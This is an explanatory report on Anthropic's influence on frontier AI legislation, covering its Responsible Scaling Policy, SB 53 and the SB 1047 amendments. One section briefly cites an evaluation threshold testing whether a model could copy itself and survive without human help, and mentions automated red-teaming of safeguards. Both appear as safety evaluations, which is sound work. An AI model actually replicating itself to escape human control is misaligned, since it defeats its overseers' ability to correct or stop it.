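# Safety-focused AI developers' influence on frontier AI legislation

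## The argument that safety-focused developers can improve the law, and how to test it

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. A few of them say a main reason they exist is to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that misuse or loss of control of a model causes mass casualties or very large damage. Besides making a technical case for these companies, their defenders often argue that lawmakers listen to whoever builds the technology, so a careful company that reaches the frontier will get a hearing and can use it to obtain better safety law than would otherwise pass. Critics reply that a company with billions of dollars at stake will use the same access to protect itself.

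Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the argument most openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have, says that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over how AI develops, "including policy issues and industry norms". It describes Anthropic's work as a bet that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that it is therefore better for safety-focused companies to be among those building it.

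The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a longer version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The founding plan he describes included safety techniques that competitors could adopt, responsible practices that they would feel pressure to match (he calls this the "Race to the Top"), and advocacy for legal guardrails. He argues that total risk from AI would be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He also concedes that although a leading company has more influence over others, its lead speeds up the whole field. The history of legislation can show whether the promised legal benefits arrived, but it cannot settle whether the added influence was worth speeding up the field.

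One critic, Hashim (2026), sums up the theory in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* as the belief that "leading on AI gets you a seat at the table in Washington". He wrote just after the leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, and he thought the draft made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow".

### The companies

Frazier (2026) writes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take AI's dangers seriously enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also long professed concern about the safety of advanced AI, and they serve here as comparisons. Anthropic is the main case because it makes the strongest claim and has attached its name to particular laws. Its *Policy* page lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European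 Union's Code of Practice among the measures it has advocated for. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht counts Anthropic as the only major industry player that did not reject outright SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

OpenAI and Google serve as a rough control. If either company gets as much from a legislature as Anthropic does, then size and expertise probably explain why lawmakers listened to Anthropic, and its safety mission explains at most how it used their attention.

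### State bills, preemption and compute thresholds

Most of the American law on frontier AI comes from the states. A legislator introduces a bill in one chamber, where committees hold hearings and vote on changes before the full chamber votes. The second chamber repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first must agree to the new version before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures publish the successive versions, so anyone can compare them to see roughly when a clause changed. Late changes can matter a good deal. Senate Bill (SB) 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and protects employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for that protection.

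Preemption is a federal law's power to block or override state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt with a ceiling, which forbids states to require more than the federal rule, or it can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. This choice can matter more than everything else in a bill, because a modest federal standard with a ceiling could override stricter state laws and leave the public with less protection than before. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. In December 2026 Amodei wrote, in a long reply to a critic on X, that federal law should act mainly as a floor. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a Chinese translation of the full text in its report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

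Lawmakers also have to decide which models a law covers. Many use a training compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Engineers estimate the total for a language model by multiplying the number of its adjustable parameters by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would come to 6 × 10^25 and fall below it. Developers can calculate this total before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. Some laws add a revenue test so that only large companies face the heavier duties.

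### Five channels

Frontier status could help a company shape the law in five ways. The most direct is by giving legislators a working policy to copy. Few legislators know how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a company that runs such tests already has a written procedure. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By 2026 it also had a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, and its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that federal policymakers had wanted to know what this would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement and criticises the draft bill the company then wrote. Such requests are decent evidence that a company has access to policymakers, but little evidence of whether that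 access improves the law.

A company can also vouch that compliance is feasible. Opponents of a safety bill often argue that nobody could meet its terms, and a competitor that already meets them is evidence against that claim. Amodei uses this approach in his November 2026 essay, where he lists five requirements he wants in law and then describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. These include work with embedded evaluators, outside examiners who get the kind of access an employee has. However, a company's experience only shows that similar companies can comply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more, but Frazier notes that startups still dispute that this threshold spares them the burden.

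A safety-focused developer can also help a bill by endorsing it. If every AI company opposes a bill, a wavering legislator can treat that as the industry's view, but not if one company supports it. Leicht calls this "industry cover" and reports that the reasoning behind closed doors is roughly that a rule Anthropic can accept cannot be very extreme. Amodei's own account suggests that Anthropic's support provides limited cover. In the reply that 凤凰网 translated, he recalls concluding that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company became at least neutral, and Anthropic did not yet count as large. On SB 53, he writes, the bill's author had to compromise until at least one large company besides Anthropic became neutral. If that is right, the company with the most leverage over SB 53 was a reluctant one, and its reluctance led to concessions that Anthropic's support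 could not prevent.

Public attention is a fourth channel. Few corporate policy papers make national news, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, covered Amodei's essay for Newsweek the day it appeared, a few weeks before Democrats were to take control of both houses of Congress. The essay drew attention but not agreement, and a day later Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, told readers of the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Leicht thinks attention is most valuable when a company reports facts only it can see, such as a criminal's use of its model, because a developer normally has reason to play them down. He adds that people discount such facts once the company is campaigning for a bill.

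The last channel is money, which has the least to do with safety expertise. By July 2026, Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on the condition that none of it be used to influence candidates' elections (Anthropic, 2026). Lobbying costs far less. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that the two AI companies spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia. The news division of the watchdog group POGO reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that spending by the large AI companies jumped again in the third quarter. Any rich company can spend money this way, including one that wants no rules. Money can also damage the other channels. Leicht, who had expected Anthropic to contribute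 to the Public First network, warned that opponents would then portray the company as funding people who want to slow AI down.

### Why a match does not prove influence

A company that wants weak rules, or rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, can use all five channels. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms within it, in ways that harm the public. AI looks prone to capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes to rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, and many AI experts work for the companies.

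*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and extracted the sources that each comment cited. After controlling for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. So companies do not seem to dominate the written record by overwhelming officials with technical material. However, the study covers only formal comments, and companies may share their best information with officials informally, such as by phone.

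It is harder to tell influence from coincidence. Suppose a state senator's bill gives developers 24 hours to report a serious accident. In January the state's emergency agency asks for 72 hours, because its staff already handle other reports on that timetable, and in February the senator agrees. In March a company writes to the committee to ask for 72 hours too, and in April the committee makes the change. The statute now matches the company's letter, although the letter had no effect. Comparing letters with statutes can also miss real influence, because a lobbyist may win a concession in conversation and leave no letter.

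Researchers who study rulemaking face the same difficulty. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. They report that when researchers have used computers to compare large sets of comments with the rules that followed, the requests and the outcomes have been only weakly related, if at all. One study in their review, which covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. However, other research they cite finds that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence. Statutes are even harder to study because legislators, unlike agencies, do not have to consider the comments they receive.

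### Four questions for each case

The sections that follow put the same questions to each law or bill:

1. Does a provision trace back to a company's request?
2. Did the request make the rule stricter or weaker?
3. Would the outcome have been the same without the company?
4. What did the position cost the company, or earn it?

Tracing a provision to a developer requires evidence of a request made before the text changed and, ideally, an explanation of the change from the bill's author. Much of this evidence is not available to outsiders. In the reply that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei writes that most of Anthropic's policy work happens in private, and that the company asks for the same things there as it does in public. The leaked draft of October 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to check this claim. Amodei conceded that the draft's preemption language was too broad and said he had not read the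 text himself.

Whether a request weakened a rule depends on what the result is compared with. An amended bill can be weaker than the version introduced and still, if it passes, leave the law stricter than it was before. Amodei defends Anthropic's work on SB 1047 this way, since he believes the original version never had a chance of becoming law. He also argues that agencies that have to justify their decisions, for instance to a court, are often more rigorous in practice than agencies with unlimited power to block a model, even though unlimited power sounds tougher. He may be right, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to avoid a blocked release, and he acknowledges that it can look that way.

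On the third question, the participants disagree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with "helping to pass" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Leicht, who is broadly sympathetic to the company, suspects that SB 53 was "somewhat politically overdetermined", meaning that it had enough support to pass anyway. No one can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the usable evidence is indirect: how close the votes were, who else pushed for the bills, and what happened to similar bills that Anthropic stayed out of.

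A company gives up very little by backing a rule it already follows, so what it loses by taking a position is evidence about its motives. Anthropic's positions have brought it some trouble. Leicht mentions a missing invitation to a White House AI event and repeated public criticism from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Amodei recalls an investor's threats over SB 1047. The company has also benefited. By Amodei's account, many recruits chose it for its responsible practices, which makes a reputation for safety a commercial asset, and one that can lose value. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive once its draft was out. Other setbacks are hard to attribute to its politics. In mid-2026 export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, but officials also made OpenAI delay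 the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported.

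## How company safety policies became a model for legislation, 2023–2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first safety framework published by a frontier developer. In it, Anthropic promises that if a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things, the company will have certain protections ready before going further. Within a year a California senator was telling opponents that his bill only required what companies had already promised to do.

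### How the first framework worked

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its main model at the time, at ASL-2 because it could sometimes supply facts about weapons that were hard to find elsewhere, but not reliably enough to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

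Anthropic also promised to test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units, so the warning is set at 10. If a test at 9 units finds nothing, the next takes place at 36, which is later than intended but still well below 60.

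Reaching a threshold triggered two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to secure an ASL-3 model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against criminals and other attackers not backed by a state before training the model further. It also could not let anyone use the model, even inside the company, until experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

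If a test indicated danger and the required security was not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and study the result. It could resume if it decided that the test had been too cautious, wrote a new one and amended the policy. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. The company said it would plan its finances so that it could afford such a pause. However, Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do next. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

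### Who thought of it

Much of the policy's design came from outside Anthropic. The company credited Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and ARC Evals, the centre's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR. When it announced the policy, it thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired it.

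A week later the team set out its own version in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wrote that a good policy should state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections the developer needs, how it will test, how it will respond (by pausing if necessary), and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. It hoped that developers would work out the practical details and that regulators could later draw on their experience and hire their staff. Some supporters already treated these policies as a political programme. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay critical of campaigns for a general pause in AI development, called RSPs a "very concrete policy proposal". In October 2023 METR edited its page because readers feared it would seem to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

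A legislator had taken up the idea before Anthropic published anything on it. Time magazine reported on 13 September 2023 that the California state senator Scott Wiener was proposing SB 294, an "intent bill" stating the legislature's aims and leaving the detailed text for later. Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that developers would have to practise "responsible scaling" and submit plans describing the risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and the conditions under which adding new capabilities would be dangerous. The office had consulted ARC, and the announcement quoted Christiano in support.

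So the RSP and the first California proposal seem to share a source in ARC, a small research group that sold no AI models. Wiener also consulted unnamed people in industry, and Anthropic may have been among them, but the announcement names only ARC. The apparent shared source weakens the claim that lawmakers needed a safety-focused frontier company to show them the idea. But ARC could not show that a commercial developer would accept such a policy or manage to follow it.

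### From one company to sixteen

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical on several kinds of danger, and OpenAI promised to release only those rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Later that month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

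Anthropic (2026) later counted the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as a success for the RSP and wrote that both had arrived "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's took eight. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This is reasonable evidence for the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, but governments were also encouraging developers to adopt safety measures. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-2 measures for released models overlapped substantially with them. The British government was also promoting company safety policies before its own AI summit that autumn.

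By March 2026, Williams and Freund had counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, so by their count at least four of the 16 Seoul signatories had not followed through with one.

### From a promise to a legal duty

Wiener used the voluntary policies to answer the complaint that safety rules would cripple the industry. His next bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety and security protocol and follow it. In August 2024, Payment Expert (2024) quoted his reply to OpenAI, which opposed the bill. He said the bill asked large AI labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 had cited the same promises as part of its argument for leaving the matter to the national government, listing the White House commitments among several federal and international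 efforts already under way.

Wiener used the argument again in 2025, when his office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. It helped his argument that companies hostile to his bills had made the commitments too. The White House and Seoul commitments, both organised by governments, let him say that the whole industry was willing, rather than just Anthropic, an unusual company.

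Wiener had at first wanted more than the companies had offered. Under the SB 294 outline, a reviewing body would have assessed developers' plans and carried out audits as needed, and developers would have faced strong liability for harm from foreseeable risks. Anthropic's RSP gave no outside body such powers and created no liability.

### Did practice show that a legal duty was feasible?

When the California legislature voted on SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic had followed its safety policy for less than a year. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in a review of that period. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin because Anthropic's methods could not predict it with confidence.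 The company judged that these lapses had not made its models meaningfully less safe.

The trouble with the margin supports a common industry argument that legislators should not write technical details into statutes. If a law had copied the margin from the 2023 policy, it would have required a measurement that the company that wrote the policy could not reliably make.

The expensive parts of the policy were still untested in 2024. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and later reported that it had done so at reasonable cost. It is much less hopeful about higher levels, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Legislators in 2024 therefore had good evidence that a large developer could write a framework and run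 tests on a schedule, but almost none about whether it would stop training when its own rules required it to.

### Did the companies write their own standard?

METR and ARC outlined the safety policies, but each company chose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. A law that requires such a policy but specifies little of its contents makes the company's choices the legal standard. METR had expected outsiders to ask for more than developers imposed on themselves.

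SB 53 asked for less than the 2023 RSP on one important point, the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, described that promise as perhaps the RSP's most notable feature. SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developers, and Anthropic praised the law for keeping that flexibility. The critics therefore have a stronger case about the contents of the frameworks than about the duty to have one, which people outside the companies were the first to want.

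### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic had always said that it would revise the RSP. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, dropped the sixfold margin, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. The 2023 policy had allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster. A less visible change in the second version, which Williams and Freund note, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

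Two revisions in 2025 were narrower. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only a smaller group working for states. Anthropic reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the more likely danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

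Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic said its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence that others should act. It had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, and it gave the federal government's inaction on safety as another reason for the change. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the protections needed at higher levels alone, and that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition".

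Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves has moved to the recommendations. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if every rival with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. The company has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it grades itself. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, as complete ahead of schedule.

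Opinion on the rewrite is divided. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later accepted it, because Anthropic had kept its existing protections and the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They worry that other companies will cut their own commitments and offer nothing in return. They also argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

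The rewrite soon had practical consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of its own progress. Anthropic based this finding on what it expected of future models. For this threshold, it recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to withstand the best-resourced states. Its own plan consists of security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI work, tests of its models' behaviour and of its safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports. Under the 2023 rules, it would have had to pause if a model reached a new level before the required security was ready.

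### When a law enforces a document that the company can rewrite

If a law had fined developers for breaking their own frameworks, Anthropic would have violated it by running tests three days late under its three-month rule. Once the company changed the interval to six months, the same timing would have been legal. That change may well have been sensible, since Anthropic found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, but the company would have made it alone.

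Anthropic also keeps its RSP, which it describes as voluntary, separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and other laws. It can therefore choose which promises beyond the legal minimum to include in the framework, which the state enforces.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning their safety commitments. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the pause commitment from its RSP and published a long explanation. SB 53 makes a developer publish its reasons for any material change to the framework the law requires, but the developer may still loosen that framework. To prevent that, legislators would have to write minimum safeguards into the statute or give an outside body power over what the frameworks contain.

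## California's SB 1047 in 2024: what Anthropic asked for, what changed, and the veto

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for developers' safety plans and created a state office to oversee them. By the end of August, legislators had removed the office and softened the standard, partly because Anthropic had asked for changes. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill a month later. The episode is unusually well documented because Anthropic put its requests in a letter about three weeks before the text changed, and the bill's author named the company when he explained the changes.

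### The bill before August

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help develop and promote a bill. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a non-profit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which was more concerned with corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, spoke in a California State Senate press release of holding Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power".

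For a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill would at first have covered no existing model. The bill also applied to any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 the state could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

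Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

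The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It required them to certify their compliance every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. It also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. Both these companies and the developers had to publish uniform prices.

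A new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certificates, accredited the auditors, charged fees and advised the state's Attorney General about violations. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The state could have sought these penalties before any harm occurred, which is known as pre-harm enforcement. Harsher remedies, such as an order to shut a model down, would have required actual harm or an imminent threat.

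Legislators were still tightening the bill in June. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the committee proposed removing an exemption and adding the audits. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

### Anthropic's terms

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had to approve the bill before the full Assembly could vote. The company said it would not support the bill as it stood, but promised its support if the committee made every change Anthropic requested. It warned that it "may or may not" support the bill with only some of those changes.

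Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It wrote that private companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks, and that models would very likely become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. It backed what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. By then it had applied its own RSP to two product launches. It told the committee that the burden was reasonable for any company that could spend $100 million training a model. This helped Wiener, whose opponents were calling the bill too restrictive.

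Anthropic based its main argument for loosening the bill on the same experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic reasoned that state agencies with no experience of building frontier models could easily misjudge what prevents a catastrophe and burden developers with rules that did little good.

Anthropic proposed replacing most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or had a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the protocol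 fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

If a developer had skipped a standard test of whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the June bill would have let the Attorney General sue on the ground that the remaining tests did not give reasonable assurance of safety. Under Anthropic's plan, the state could have done nothing about the missing test as long as the developer described its protocol honestly and followed it, and no disaster was imminent. If terrorists later used the model to start an epidemic, the missing test would count against the developer in court. Anthropic acknowledged that the law does not treat most tools this way, since no court would blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack planned on it. It argued that AI is different because developers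 can in principle train a model to refuse.

Liability of this kind works best on a developer that believes a catastrophe is possible and could afford to pay for one. Anthropic saw it as an advantage that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, though "at their own peril". But the public would share that peril, and a disaster that killed thousands of people could cost more than the responsible company is worth. Pre-harm enforcement is meant to make such a company act before a disaster happens. However, a regulator that enforces the wrong test also leaves the public unprotected, and Anthropic's trouble with the safety margin in its first RSP gives that worry some basis.

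Most of the other requests followed from the switch to deterrence. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which would have had few standards left to set and a mandate that Anthropic considered broad and vague. It wanted whistleblower protection to cover only a developer's direct employees, and only when they reported false statements or breaches of the protocol. It feared that the existing wording would encourage leaks of trade secrets and extend to contractors as remote as food vendors. It also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident, because a 72-hour deadline would distract the people handling the incident.

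### What the committee changed

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him saying he believed he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

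The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text of SB 1047, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and with Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present the changes as harmless clarifications.

| Anthropic's request | Adopted in August? | Stricter or weaker than before |
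|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | In part. Developers faced civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders | Weaker |
| Let each company decide what its protocol contains | Mostly not. The text still prescribed the contents, but "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | Somewhat weaker |
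| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes | Clearer, and possibly stricter, on liability |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over three of its duties | Weaker |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Yes, and the Attorney General could demand the full version | Stricter on openness |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Yes, the perjury penalty went | Weaker |
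| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Yes | Weaker, with little bearing on safety |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | In part. The text used $10 million alone | Weaker, because it covered fewer developers |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | In part. The bill stopped naming deletion or shutdown as remedies | Weaker |
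| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the protocol | Mostly not. Contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process | Slightly weaker |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No | Unchanged |
| Extend incident reporting from 72 hours to 15 days | No | Unchanged |
| Remove the catch-all category of harm and exempt military uses | No | Unchanged |

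The amendment seems to have limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. The company would have let the state punish a developer that lied about its protocol or ignored it, even if nobody was in danger. According to Calvin, the amended bill let the state seek civil penalties from developers only when a violation caused harm or created an imminent risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to comply, but Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, which is a high bar.

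Anthropic had less success with the contents of the protocol. The final text set nine requirements for it, including a procedure for testing the model, the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed its own rules. The developer also had a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Within these requirements, a company could still choose its tests and safeguards.

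Anthropic's version of the fine-tuning rule differed only slightly in drafting from the adopted one, but it would have exempted more companies that fine-tuned expensive models. For a model that cost $100 million, both versions set the threshold at $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have exempted companies that spent up to $100 million on fine-tuning it, while the adopted version exempted only those that spent less than $10 million.

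The bill also became stricter in ways that Anthropic had not requested. Auditors would have to follow binding state rules instead of the Division's optional guidance, and would face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. Developers would have to publish redacted audit reports. The final text started the annual audits in 2026, two years earlier than the June version. It also kept the Board of Frontier Models, which was to have supervised the Division, and expanded it from five members to nine.

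### Who else had asked

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill's text. The clearest example is that Anthropic asked for the quality of a developer's safety protocol to be a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the amended bill included such a provision.

Other changes came from several sources. At the June hearing, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, Wiener had already committed to further amendments on enforcement and whistleblowers, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. Many critics doubted that the Frontier Model Division would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology, according to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*. Calvin attributed the division's removal to stakeholders who worried about bureaucracy, and the end of uniform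 pricing to complaints from startups and larger companies.

Users of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were the most worried about fine-tuning. They feared that the bill would make developers liable for what strangers did with their models, and that developers would stop releasing them. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised the objections of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought that a shutdown requirement would hold back university researchers already short of data and computing power. Wiener had also made earlier changes for the open-source community, so its complaints probably influenced the new $10 million threshold at least as much as Anthropic's letter did.

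Even some of the bill's opponents supported its whistleblower protections. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, wrote on 19 August that they would back those provisions, citing recent reports that OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from raising safety concerns. This support may help explain why Wiener left the protections mostly intact although Anthropic wanted them narrower.

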